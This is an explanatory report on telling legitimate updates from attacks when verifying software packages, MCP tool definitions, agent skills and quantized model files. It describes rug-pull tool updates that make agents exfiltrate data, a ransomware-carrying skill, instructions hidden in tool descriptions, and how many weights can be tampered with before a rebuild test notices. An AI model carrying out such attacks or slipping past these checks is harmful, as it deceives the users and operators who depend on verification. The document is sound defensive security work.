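# Telling legitimate changes from attacks when verifying the origin and capabilities of models and software

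## What is being verified, and which changes are legitimate

Verifying origin and capability means checking a piece of software or an AI model (the *artifact*) against a trusted record (the *reference*) before relying on it, and again whenever it changes. The reference may be a hash, a file, a schema or a set of past responses. Artifacts usually do change, mostly for good reasons. Developers fix bugs, projects move to new accounts, and publishers compress large models so that they run on smaller machines. An attacker will therefore try to make a harmful change look like one of these. Rejecting every change would stop the attacker, but it would also block the updates that users need.

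### Artifacts, and two questions to ask of them

Artifacts differ in how much of them a user can see. A *weight file* holds the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who downloads it can inspect every bit. A *software package* is a bundle of code from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A *tool definition* describes a function available to an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out steps. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server lists each tool with a description and a typed schema for its inputs. The code behind the definition may run on someone else's machine. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an *agent skill* as a folder with one required file, which holds a name, a short description and instructions in plain language.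 The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run.

A *served model* gives users the least to inspect, because they never receive it as a file. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a public model name refers to a configuration of weights, system prompts, safety filters and serving software that the provider assembles at the time of the request. The provider may change any of these and keep the name.

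In an invented example, a developer named Dana publishes Invoice Reader, a tool that reads PDF invoices from one folder and returns the totals. It ships with a small language model. An accounting firm examines version 1.4 and approves it.

From then on, the firm has two questions about any copy of the tool. The first is about *provenance*, meaning where the copy came from and what anyone did to it on the way. The second is about *capability*, meaning whether the tool can do what the firm approved and no more. Verifying a tool's provenance establishes very little about its capabilities. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers advertised a skill as a GIF converter. Once a user had approved it, the skill downloaded and ran ransomware. It would have passed a provenance check because it came unaltered from its authors.

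Li and colleagues define the gap as the actions in *A* but not in *D*, where *D* is the set of actions a skill declares and *A* is the set of all actions open to the agent. The user approves the skill based on *D*, but installation grants *A*, so the user never knowingly authorizes the difference. A declaration alone does not close this gap. Skill developers can list permitted tools in an optional field, which Claude Code applies, but Anthropic's Agent SDK does not read the field, so the list restricts nothing there.

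A model can also be less capable than its provider claims. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, study the case where a provider advertises a large model but secretly runs a cheaper one.

### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any practical size into a short string of bits, called the digest, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies this family of functions and describes the two properties that matter here: any change to the input will almost certainly produce a different digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. If the firm recorded the digest of version 1.4 and today's file gives the same digest, the firm has the same file, bit for bit. The match does not show who made the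 file or whether version 1.4 was safe. A mismatch is even less informative, because the new digest will look unrelated to the old one whether someone corrected a spelling mistake or added a hidden back door.

The digest also identifies a file rather than a name, so careful users *pin* one exact version or hash, meaning that they approve it and treat any other as unapproved. Pinning a name gives a weaker guarantee. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request thousands of times to six OpenAI model names and logged the configuration identifier returned with each answer. Four of the names included a date and were supposed to stay fixed, but each returned between 37 and 163 different identifiers. OpenAI does not publicly document exactly what the identifier covers, so a new value does not prove new behaviour, but users of those names could not tell whether the configuration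 was still the one somebody had evaluated.

A digital signature ties a digest to a key, and through the key to a person or organisation. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Large models consist of many files, so a publisher can sign a list of their hashes. NVIDIA does this for the models it hosts in its catalogue, using the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025) that the format is meant to let organisations check that a model is authentic and untampered. A valid signature is no evidence that the contents are harmless. Nor is it evidence that the key's rightful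 owner meant to sign them, since a thief with the key can produce equally valid signatures.

A *provenance attestation* applies the same mechanism to an artifact's history. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software builds, defines provenance as metadata on how a build produced its outputs, including the platform and the parameters. The registries that publish attestations acknowledge their limits. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that established provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code, and PyPI's *Security model* makes the same distinction between knowing where a package came from and having reason to trust it.

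On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious artifacts across 42 packages of TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), they had run their own code inside the project's legitimate release process. The attestations were cryptographically valid and accurately named the repository, workflow and builder, so a user who required the expected builder would have accepted the packages. The sign of the attack, which was not in the attestations, was that both runs that published the packages had ended in failure. Provenance does stop a cruder attacker who registers an impostor package, because he cannot produce an attestation from a repository he does not control.

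### Three legitimate changes and their imitations

**An upgrade and a rug pull.** Dana releases version 1.5 of Invoice Reader, which accepts an optional currency setting and has a rewritten description. Both kinds of change are routine, and *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which covers 515 MCP servers, lists them among the ways tools evolve. A *rug pull* is an update that turns an approved tool to a harmful purpose. Version 1.5 would be one if it also copied each invoice to an outside address. According to Li and colleagues, agent skills are vulnerable because the user's consent attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so a modified skill inherits that consent. They cite reports of skills that their authors built to be harmless at first and to receive a malicious payload once enough people had installed them. An honest update and a rug pull can come through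 the same channel, from the same account, with equally valid signatures. The only way to tell them apart is to examine what changed, and even that is hard when the harmful part is a sentence in a description.

Dana founds a company and moves the tool from her personal account to the company's, under a slightly different name. If she moves identical files, their hashes still match and the firm has no cause for concern. The first new release is harder to verify because its hash will be new. A *squatter*, an impostor that copies the name or description of a trusted artifact, will also appear under a new account with a similar name and an explanation for the change. Such an attack can take little effort. Li and colleagues note that one skill marketplace that suffered a large campaign of this sort accepted uploads from any account more than a week old.

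Dana's move also abandons her old name. If a stranger registers it, users who still point to it will receive the stranger's code as a routine update. Unlike a squatter, the stranger doesn't have to persuade anyone to install something new, because users already trust the old name. PyPI advises users to look out for a change in a project's Trusted Publisher (the outside build service that a project authorises to release its packages), because it may mean that control has changed hands maliciously. That is sound advice, but Dana's honest move might well raise the same suspicion. A notice signed with her old key would help, provided that she still has the key and nobody else does.

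**A lossy conversion and a tampered one.** Dana wants Invoice Reader to run on ordinary laptops, so she *quantizes* its model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the model's three billion weights from 6 gigabytes to about 1.5, but it discards information and shifts the answers slightly. Suppose somebody else offers a quantized copy with weights altered to make the model misread invoices from a certain supplier. Neither file matches the original's hash or exactly reproduces its answers. Unless someone can repeat the conversion and get the same file, the hash can't show which copy was tampered with. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the same problem for people who use a model through a third-party host. These users cannot rule out changes made to improve efficiency, remove guardrails or bias the answers.

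The same quantized file can be legitimate in one setting and illegitimate in another. Cai and colleagues count quantization as an attack because, in their scenario, the provider serves the quantized model while charging for the full-precision one it promised. Dana's smaller model is legitimate because she labels it as quantized. Legitimacy here depends on what the publisher disclosed and the user accepted, which can't be determined by measuring the file.

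### Counting a test's mistakes

Suppose the firm wants to know how well an automatic test separates legitimate updates from attacks. It collects 250 updates to tools like Invoice Reader, including 50 that its staff built as attacks. The other 200 are *benign controls*, which are legitimate changes or unchanged artifacts used to check whether the test raises false alarms. These counts are invented.

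| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Benign controls | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The *detection rate*, also called recall, sensitivity or power, is the share of attacks that the test flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate cases that the test flags, here 10 out of 200, or 5 per cent. Of the 55 cases flagged, 45 are attacks, or 82 per cent. This share falls as attacks become rarer, even if both rates stay the same.

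Most tests produce a score, such as the proportion of sample invoices on which the old and new versions disagree, and raise an alarm when it passes a *threshold*. With a lower threshold, the firm might catch 48 of the 50 attacks (96 per cent) and wrongly stop 30 of the 200 honest updates (15 per cent). A plain hash comparison has no threshold to adjust. If all 200 honest updates changed the file, it would flag all of them and every attack, so its detection rate and false alarm rate would both be 100 per cent. If the firm had instead used 200 untouched copies of version 1.4 as its controls, the false alarm rate would have been zero. A false alarm rate therefore means little without a description of the controls.

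The meaning of "positive" also depends on the purpose of the test. When testing for changes, a positive result is evidence of a difference. Cai and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the provider serves exactly the advertised model, so a false positive means wrongly accusing an honest provider. When testing for descent, a positive result is evidence of a resemblance. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another, for instance by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on new data. The starting hypothesis is that the two models are no closer than unrelated models would be, so a false positive means mistaking an unrelated model for a derived one. A company that believes the result may go to court, or withdraw and retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it. *Provable Model Provenance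 Set for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this error false attribution and presents a method that aims to keep its rate at a chosen level. The "control models" of Nikolić and colleagues are unrelated models that supply a baseline for coincidental agreement, not benign controls.

A change detector that flags Dana's quantized model as different from the original is right, and so is a descent test that flags it as derived from the original. But a firm that permits quantized copies would record the change detector's alarm in its table as a false alarm, while a firm that requires the original weights would record it as a success. A firm therefore has to decide what counts as unchanged before it can fill in the table, and four definitions are in use.

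An exact match accepts an artifact only if its hash equals the recorded one. *Canonicalization* rewrites both artifacts into a standard form before comparing them, which removes an agreed list of harmless differences, such as timestamps. A match within measured noise accepts a model if its answers differ from the reference answers by no more than the genuine model's answers vary between runs. The last approach lets the artifact change as long as it gains no authority or its behaviour stays the same. *SchemaCaps* (2026), for example, accepts a tool update without question only if the old version already permitted every authority-bearing input that the new version permits.

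## Requiring an exact match: hashes, pinned versions and rebuilt model files

An exact match is the strictest of the four definitions of "unchanged". It never raises a false alarm if the honest process has only one possible output. For example, if Dana's build always turns the same source into the same file, then a file with a different hash did not come from that source by that build. Liu and Tsai (2026) argue in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a mismatch in a model file implies tampering if the honest output is unique, nobody can find two files with the same hash, and at least one person who repeats the process does so faithfully.

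Requiring an exact match has advantages that no statistical test offers. There is no threshold to set, so the firm does not have to trade missed attacks against false alarms. An attacker gains nothing by making only a small change or by knowing exactly how the test works.

Exact matching suits downloads, because the only legitimate result is a copy of the original. It doesn't suit updates, which are meant to change the file, so a firm that still requires an exact match has to approve each version separately. Conversions such as quantization are less clear-cut. Two honest people may convert the same model and get different bytes, depending on details that publishers rarely write down.

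### Asking again at every change

When a server offers Invoice Reader through MCP, the firm's client program receives the tool's definition and asks an employee to approve it. After that, the client usually identifies the tool by its name. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) point out in *ETDI* that a standard client typically does not fetch the whole definition again and compare it before each use, so a rug pull triggers no new request for consent. Their example is a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which a user allows to access the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later the provider rewrites the code on the server but keeps the label "v1.0", and the tool begins to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds.

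ETDI (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface) is their proposed extension to MCP. The provider signs each definition, which includes the name, description, schema, version number and required permissions, and must issue a new signed version whenever any of these changes. The client keeps the version and hash that the user approved. Bhatt and colleagues set out its behaviour in pseudo-code, which comes to this:

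| Definition received | What the client does |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A tool it has not met before | Asks the user |
| Approved version, same hash | Accepts without asking |
| Approved version, different hash | Logs tampering and asks the user |
| Newer version | Asks the user |
| Older version | Logs a warning and follows the operator's policy |

Exact matching is close to ideal when a definition's hash changes but its version number doesn't. Every change requires a new version, so an honest provider would send such a definition only through carelessness, and the client could refuse it. Bhatt and colleagues instead have the client ask the user, who may well approve the definition without checking it.

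A more serious limit is that the hash covers the tool's definition, whereas the Daily Wallpaper attack changed the code behind it. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal list of requests it accepts and responses it returns, which would expose a tool that began to require new inputs. But the altered wallpaper tool could keep accepting the same requests and returning the same responses, in which case its hash would still match. To stop it, the host would have to enforce the permissions the user granted, which did not include reading documents. ETDI also provides for this enforcement, but that is access control and doesn't depend on comparing hashes.

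The proposal is also inconsistent about which changes require a new version. Bhatt and colleagues first require one for any change to the definition, including its metadata, but later for changes to "security-relevant aspects", such as permissions and the schema. If Dana had only rewritten Invoice Reader's description, the firm would have to approve the tool again under the broad rule but not under the narrow one. Yet the agent's language model reads the description, and an attacker can hide an instruction there. The broad rule is safer, but it produces more approval requests. Bhatt and colleagues say that designing those requests is a challenge, and they support ETDI with a security analysis rather than user trials.

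The same problem arises when the agent changes instead of the tool. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent must consent to each clause of another agent's usage policy before using its services. The agent may later run on a different model, which might interpret the same clause differently. The consent record therefore includes a SHA-256 fingerprint of the agent's model identifier, its list of tools and its reasoning configuration, such as the system prompt and the temperature (which controls how random the output is). If the fingerprint changes, the agent must evaluate every clause again before its next call. A new policy or a new human principal (the person the agent acts for) also requires fresh consent.

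Kadaboina concedes that it is unclear which changes count as "material". A small edit to a prompt template may not affect how the agent interprets the policy, while a new model version almost certainly will. A hash can't distinguish the two, so the protocol requires new consent whenever the fingerprint changes. A later version of the protocol might compare the old and new configurations and let immaterial changes pass. For now, the called service can choose to let consent lapse only when its own policy changes, which suits low-stakes uses. The protocol also doesn't yet define a grace period, so a change in the middle of a long task immediately blocks all further calls.

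The fingerprint can also fail to change when it should. The calling agent reports it, and the called service cannot check it. Even an honest agent hashes the name of its model, not the weights. If a provider changes the model without renaming it, which may happen, judging by Ristea and Mavroudis's logs, the fingerprint stays the same and nobody asks for new consent.

Asking users to approve a tool again also doesn't guarantee that they read what they are approving. Kadaboina built a system for a consumer technology company that made users accept each new version of its terms of service. It recorded exactly who had accepted which version, but the median visit to the acceptance screen lasted under four seconds. Part of the case for Anumati is that an agent can read every clause, but ETDI asks people to approve changes. Its pseudo-code shows the user the new definition without comparing it to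 the old one, so an employee has to work out what changed in version 1.5.

### Old versions with genuine signatures

If the firm pins the hash of version 1.4, nobody can pass off version 1.3 in its place. An organisation with many machines may prefer a looser rule and accept any release that a trusted publisher has signed. An attacker can then offer an old release with a known security hole. Signatures do not stop this *downgrade attack*, because the publisher did sign the old release and nobody has altered it since. ETDI leaves the operator to set a policy on accepting older definitions. In its pseudo-code, a client with no such policy records the older definition as the approved one.

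Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, tested a system in which each site that runs robots keeps a folder of the public keys it trusts, and an installer checks every package against them. They ran 1,000 trials of each of five attacks with the installer in its strict mode. The installer refused every package that came from an unknown publisher, had been altered, carried a forged signature or came from a publisher whose key the operator had removed. These perfect scores are unsurprising, since each of these attacks fails either a signature check or a lookup in a list.

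The installer refused none of the downgrades until Qin and colleagues added a minimum-version pin, a rule that rejects any release below a version the operator has set. With the pin, it refused 966 of 1,000. The other 34 all had version strings with irregular spacing or pre-release suffixes, which the comparison did not convert to a standard form. Adding a trailing space to "1.4.0" produces a different string, although people read it as the same version. A suffix can change the order, since 1.5.0-rc1 (a release candidate) normally comes before 1.5.0. A program has to interpret the version strings to decide which release is older, because hashes don't indicate release order.

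Qin and colleagues say the fix is mechanical. The 3.4 per cent depends on the mix of version strings in their trials, and another run with a different random seed gave 2.4 per cent. It doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker can search the publisher's old releases for a version with an awkward name rather than draw one at random.

### Why a converted model has no single hash

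A signature on a quantized copy does not show that the copy was faithfully made from the original model. On public sites, the person who quantizes a model is usually not its developer, and Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a tampered copy. To check the copy against the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

That requires knowing exactly what the converter did, and a label such as "4-bit" leaves most of it out. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what else a quantized model's identity depends on, including the method, the calibration data, any layers left unquantized, the software version and the hardware. Liu and Tsai work with GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. They write the conversion as *Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*), where *Q* is the quantized file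 and the other letters stand for five kinds of input:

| Input | What it includes | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, *W* | The full-precision model fed to the converter | Often public |
| Recipe, *θ* | The number format for each tensor (a block of the model's weights) | An overall name on the model's web page; the details are in the finished file |
| Calibration data, *C* | Statistics on how much each weight matters, from running the model on sample text | Only the publisher's own copy will do |
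| Other components, *M* | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | Copied from the published file |
| Build environment, *E* | Converter release, compiler, processor type and floating-point settings | Sometimes the release, almost never the rest |

A compiler can affect a model's weights because of *block quantization*. The converter divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a low-bit whole number, or code, so that two 4-bit codes fit in one byte. For each block it also stores a scale and, in some formats, an offset. Ignoring the offset, the program recovers the approximate weight by multiplying its code by the scale.

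In an invented block, the four weights are 0.11, −0.32, 0.50 and 0.07. With a scale of 0.070, the nearest codes are 2, −5, 7 and 1, which decode to 0.14, −0.35, 0.49 and 0.07. With a scale of 0.072, the second code becomes −4 and the others stay the same. The squared errors total about 0.0019 for the first scale and 0.0022 for the second. In llama.cpp's "k-quant" formats, the converter searches for the scale with the smallest total error, and counts errors on important weights more heavily if it has calibration data.

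When two scales are nearly tied, the last digit of the arithmetic can determine which one is chosen, and that digit depends on how the computer evaluates expressions such as *a* × *b* + *c*. It can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can fuse the two operations and round once. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 in two ways. If it rounds the product to 5.61 first, it gets 0.01. If it fuses the operations, it keeps the full product, 5.6088, and gets 0.0088. Programmers call this fusing *floating-point contraction*, and whether it happens depends on the compiler. In Liu and Tsai's tests with a recent llama.cpp release, the default build fused these operations on an ARM-based Apple machine but not on an x86 Linux machine.

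They converted one 1.5-billion-parameter model into four formats on both machines. Each machine reproduced its own output exactly in ten repeats, but the two machines' outputs differed for every format except Q8_0, an 8-bit format that doesn't use the k-quant search for a scale. All the differing bytes were in the weights, so cleaning up the metadata would not have made the files match.

Switching off contraction in the compiler made all four formats identical across the two machines. Others had already reported both the problem and this remedy, and Liu and Tsai confirmed them independently. *Perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 per cent, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. They measured this for only one model, one format and one body of text. A single compiler setting can therefore give the conversion a unique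 output on the platforms they tested, as exact matching requires.

### Trying to rebuild published files

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. For each of the rest, they read the header of one representative file and checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and any calibration data, and whether the converter version and build environment were recorded. None of the 198 repositories passed these checks.

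The zero partly reflects the GGUF format, which has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their repositories. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, and none gave the compiler, processor type or contraction setting used for the conversion. For 148 repositories, only this record was missing, though that count accepts the parent model's public weights as the source for a fine-tuned model. If the repository itself has to supply the full-precision file, the number with obtainable sources falls to 111. For 44 of the representative files, Liu and Tsai did not establish that the build environment affects the output. The census therefore measures what publishers record, and a verifier might still rebuild some of the files by guessing the missing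 details.

They tried this on four of the repositories, three with Qwen3.5 models and one with an older Qwen2.5 model, all from a publisher who discloses more than most. From each they took two target files, one in Q8_0 and one in Q4_K_M, a common preset of about 4 bits. Using only the information in the model cards, they rebuilt one of the eight files, a Q8_0. After adding two settings that the cards omit, the contraction setting and the exact recipe for each tensor, they rebuilt seven of the eight bit for bit on the x86 machine.

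The recipe was missing because "Q4_K_M" does not fully describe what the publisher did. For the three Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some tensors at full precision and stored others at 5, 6 or 8 bits, so the standard preset produced different files. Liu and Tsai read the actual formats from the header of the published file. They then rebuilt all 23 published formats of the smallest model, after matching none using the format names alone. For IBM's Granite, 263 of the 363 tensors in the Q4_K_M file matched when they used only the name, and all 363 matched when they used the recipe.

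The failures show that bit-for-bit comparison can reject an honest publisher's files. On the ARM machine, only five of the eight files matched. In two of the others, a single tensor differed because the processors encoded blocks of zeros differently, although the values were the same. The older model's Q4_K_M file matched on neither machine. Its converter release tailored the code to the processor of the machine the converter was built on. Liu and Tsai could not find the original combination in six attempts, the best of which matched 170 of 339 tensors, even though they had the source weights, the calibration data and the release number.

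Even the successful rebuilds exactly matched the originals only in their weights. The converter writes the calibration file's local path into the metadata, so Liu and Tsai compared only the tensor data. People who rebuild ordinary software packages have long dealt with similar harmless differences.

For one model, Liu and Tsai ran the same calibration calculation as the publisher on the same text, but none of the 186 sets of statistics matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005 per cent, but when they converted the model with their own statistics, 141 of its 335 tensors changed. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file and a recorded hash for it.

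### When honest builds differ

If a verifier cannot reproduce the publisher's environment, a rebuilt file may differ from the published one even when neither has been tampered with, so a mismatch no longer implies tampering. The verifier can still check whether the difference looks like one a compiler would produce. Liu and Tsai studied this by converting the stored codes back into ordinary weights and measuring how much each weight differed between two files. They expressed each difference as a fraction of the standard deviation (σ) of the weights in the same tensor.

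Changing the compiler's contraction setting moved 0.22 per cent of the weights in a Q4_K_M file, with a median shift of 0.014σ. Simulated tampering, which changed randomly chosen codes in an untampered build by one step, moved each affected weight by a median of about 0.27σ, roughly 20 times as far. The compiler setting mostly changes the scale slightly, which shifts a weight by a fraction of a step, while a changed code shifts its weight by at least one whole step, however few weights are altered.

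They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1σ. Honest builds produced some of these too, and how many depended on which environments they compared:

| Honest files compared | Weights that moved by more than 0.1σ |
|---|---|
| Two builds on the ARM machine, contraction on and off | 0.018% |
| The same, with calibration data | 0.034% |
| A build tailored to the x86 processor against the reference build | 0.13–0.19% |

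A verifier who doesn't know where a file came from must allow for the noisiest honest builds. Liu and Tsai set the alarm threshold just above 0.19 per cent, the largest value among five pairs of honest builds. At that threshold, the test caught every tampered model in which at least 0.2 per cent of the weights had changed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an attacker could alter up to about two million weights at random without triggering the alarm.

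The number falls to about 200,000 if the verifier knows which two environments produced the files, and rises above two million if the verifier has to allow for more environments. Each honest environment the verifier tolerates gives the attacker more room.

The false alarm rate is much less certain than the floor. The test raised no alarms on the five benign pairs, but Liu and Tsai had used those pairs to set the threshold, so it could not have raised any. Their only independent benign control was one published file, at 0.13 per cent. All the pairs came from a single family of models. An unfamiliar compiler or processor might well produce a benign file above the threshold.

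The floor also applies only to changes scattered at random, so the statistic can miss edits aimed at a particular output. A source model can also be prepared so that it misbehaves after an honest conversion, as *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed for GGUF. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend making exact comparison possible, rather than offering the statistic as a defence. Exact comparison would expose any edit made during the conversion, but not a malicious source model.

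### Making exact comparison possible

Their proposal starts with switching contraction off by default in llama.cpp's quantization code, a change that was still awaiting acceptance in September 2026. Whoever converts a model would then sign a *manifest*, a list that commits to the source weights, recipe, calibration file, other components and build environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Ordinary users would check the log instead of rebuilding anything. Publishers would still have to record the converter version and processor type, because the identical results hold only for the releases, formats and machines that Liu and Tsai tested.

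A verifier could instead rebuild a file in every plausible environment and accept it if any rebuild matches. This keeps the comparison exact, but the list of environments must include the right one. In a pilot on another older model, Liu and Tsai made four honest rebuilds and got three different files, none of which matched the published one.

Checking a random sample of the file would be cheaper, but it works worst against small changes. Suppose that the file has *N* units, that an attacker has altered *m* of them, and that the verifier rebuilds *k* units chosen at random. The probability of catching at least one altered unit is

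*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. To keep *P* fixed, *k* has to grow roughly in proportion to *N*/*m*. GGUF's k-quant formats group weights into units of 256, so a model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million units. If the attacker has altered 100 of them, a sample of about 810,000, or 3 per cent of the file, gives a 95 per cent chance of detection. If he has altered only one, the verifier must rebuild 95 per cent of the file for the same chance. Sampling may not even save the download, because checking the source weights against an ordinary hash requires the whole original file, about 14 gigabytes for a model of this size.

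## Ignoring known harmless differences: rebuilt software packages

Anyone who has a package's source code can rebuild the package and compare the result with the published file. A mismatch may expose an attack on the build process, which a review of the source would miss. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, as an example. Attackers hijacked the project's automated build and added a cryptocurrency miner to the files it published on PyPI. A rebuild from the same source on a clean machine would not have contained the miner.

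Honest rebuilds usually differ from the published file too, because an archive may record its build time, the order of its files and the version of the build tool. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues rebuilt thousands of popular Python releases with two independent tools. Only 15.4 per cent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 per cent of the other's matched the published files byte for byte. A firm that investigated every mismatch would have to check about four releases in five. The researchers argue that engineers who keep getting alarms about harmless differences lose trust in the tool and start to ignore real alarms as well.

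Canonicalization is meant to keep known harmless differences from making rebuilt packages fail a comparison. It rewrites each package *A* in a standard form, norm(*A*), and treats *A* and *B* as equivalent when norm(*A*) = norm(*B*). The comparison is still exact and has no threshold, but its reliability depends on the rules that produce the standard form. Canonicalization would not have made the quantized models that Liu and Tsai rebuilt on different machines match, because the weights themselves differed.

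### Canonicalizing one small package

A Java library usually comes as a JAR file, a ZIP archive containing compiled classes and a manifest, which is a text file describing the contents. *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java* (Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus, 2025) gives the example of slf4j-ext 2.0.6, an extension to a logging library. The rebuilt JAR differed from the one on Maven Central, the main Java registry, only in its ZIP metadata and in the order in which its manifest listed the library's exported packages.

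OSS-Rebuild, a Google project that rebuilds open-source packages, has rules for the first of these. They put the files in a fixed order and standardize the timestamps and compression. Chains-Rebuild, which Sharma and colleagues developed from OSS-Rebuild, also sorts the list in the manifest. Simplified to two exported packages, the process looks like this:

| Stage | ZIP metadata | Exported packages | Hashes |
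|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | Different | "ext, agent" in one file, "agent, ext" in the other | Different |
| After OSS-Rebuild's rules | Same | Still in different orders | Different |
| After sorting the manifest as well | Same | "agent, ext" in both | Same |

The matching hashes belong to the rewritten copies. The published file keeps its original hash, which a firm can still pin.

Sorting the list is safe because its order doesn't affect which packages the library exports. Other differences are riskier to remove. For example, some builds embed a Git branch name in the compiled code, and these names follow no convention. Sharma and colleagues advise against a rule that removes them, since it might also remove a meaningful difference. They would rather have the publisher stop embedding the name.

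### Why Java rebuilds differ

Sharma and colleagues took their data from Reproducible Central, a project that rebuilds Java libraries and records the results. They collected 7,961 releases with at least one file that did not match its rebuilt copy, 12,283 such files in all, and sorted the differences into six causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Build manifests | The username of whoever built the file |
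| Software bills of materials (lists of components) | A new serial number for each build |
| File system | File permissions that depend on the machine's settings |
| Compiled code | A different compiler version puts constants in a different order |
| Versioning properties | The number of Git tags in the repository at the time |
| Timestamps | A build date in the generated documentation |

Timestamps were the most common cause of differences and appeared in ten kinds of places that Maven's setting for fixing the date did not cover. A few differences in notices and configuration files fitted none of the six causes. Sharma and colleagues list these as "mysteries" and propose no remedy.

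OSS-Rebuild's rules made 1,165 of the 12,283 pairs identical (9.5 per cent), while Chains-Rebuild made 3,036 identical (24.7 per cent). Part of the improvement comes from deleting two files of build information, `git.properties` and `pom.properties`, before the comparison. This rule is crude because a program can read either file while it runs, so a change in the file is harmless only if no program relies on it.

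In 898 pairs, the difference was in the *bytecode*, the compiled instructions that Java's virtual machine runs. Sharma and colleagues ran these pairs through jNorm, a tool that translates bytecode into a simpler language and removes differences between compiler versions. It made 267 pairs identical, left 478 different and crashed on the other 153. jNorm's developers had reported matching up to 99 per cent of class files, but they had compiled theirs on a single machine and varied only the compiler version. The real rebuilds also differed in the order of methods, in file paths embedded in the code, and in whether the compiler tested a condition or its opposite. Adding jNorm's 267 successes to those of Chains-Rebuild gives 2,263 full matches among the 7,961 releases.

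### What each level of equivalence guarantees

Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds*, had already proposed a scale for Java that shows how much a comparison ignores:

| Level | What counts as the same | Does a match guarantee the same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical bytes | Yes |
| 2 | Also files that differ only in parts with no effect on execution, such as line numbers, or in the order of elements | Yes, unless the program inspects its own code |
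| 3 | Also different instructions with the same meaning, such as two ways of joining strings | Yes, with the same exception, which matters more often here |
| 4 | Files that are similar enough | No |

The exception covers *reflection*, a feature that lets a running program list its own methods and fields. A program that does this could detect a change that has no other effect.

Levels 1 to 3 also require *transitivity*, which means if *A* matches *B* and *B* matches *C*, then *A* matches *C*. A similarity score cannot guarantee this, because several small differences can add up to a large one. These levels also require a tool to show why two files failed to match, so that an engineer can tell a harmless difference from a suspicious one.

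A match at level 1 gives the most certainty about the files, but it isn't always the best evidence against an attack. Two builders are most likely to produce identical files if their environments are nearly the same, and if both use the same compromised compiler, they will produce the same malicious file. Agreement between builders with different compilers is better evidence, since an attacker is unlikely to have compromised both compilers in the same way. But their files will differ more and may match only at level 3, where the firm has to trust a more complicated tool.

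Dietrich and colleagues compared 14,156 pairs of JAR files that different providers, including Google, Oracle and Red Hat, had built from equivalent source code. In 26.5 per cent of the pairs, at least one compiled class differed. The share fell to 19.6 per cent when they compared the output of Java's standard disassembler instead (level 2), and to 13.7 per cent when they used jNorm's most aggressive settings (level 3).

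Unlike these tools, DALEQ was designed for checking rebuilds. Dietrich and Hassanshahi (2025) used it to compare classes from Maven Central with rebuilt versions from Oracle and Google. It established equivalence for 85.9 per cent of the 2,158 differing classes in the Oracle comparison and 90.8 per cent of the 33,470 in the Google comparison. jNorm, on its standard settings, did so for 65.1 and 80.9 per cent.

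### Checking the source first

A rebuild can confirm a published package only if both were built from the same source. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, studied 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI and the registries for Rust and Ruby. They counted a rebuild as a match if its bytes or file contents were identical to the published package's, or if it differed only in metadata that they had listed as harmless. Depending on the registry, between 53 and 87 per cent of completed rebuilds matched. These percentages exclude packages with no public repository to rebuild from. The main obstacle was identifying the commit, or saved state of the source code, that each package was built from.

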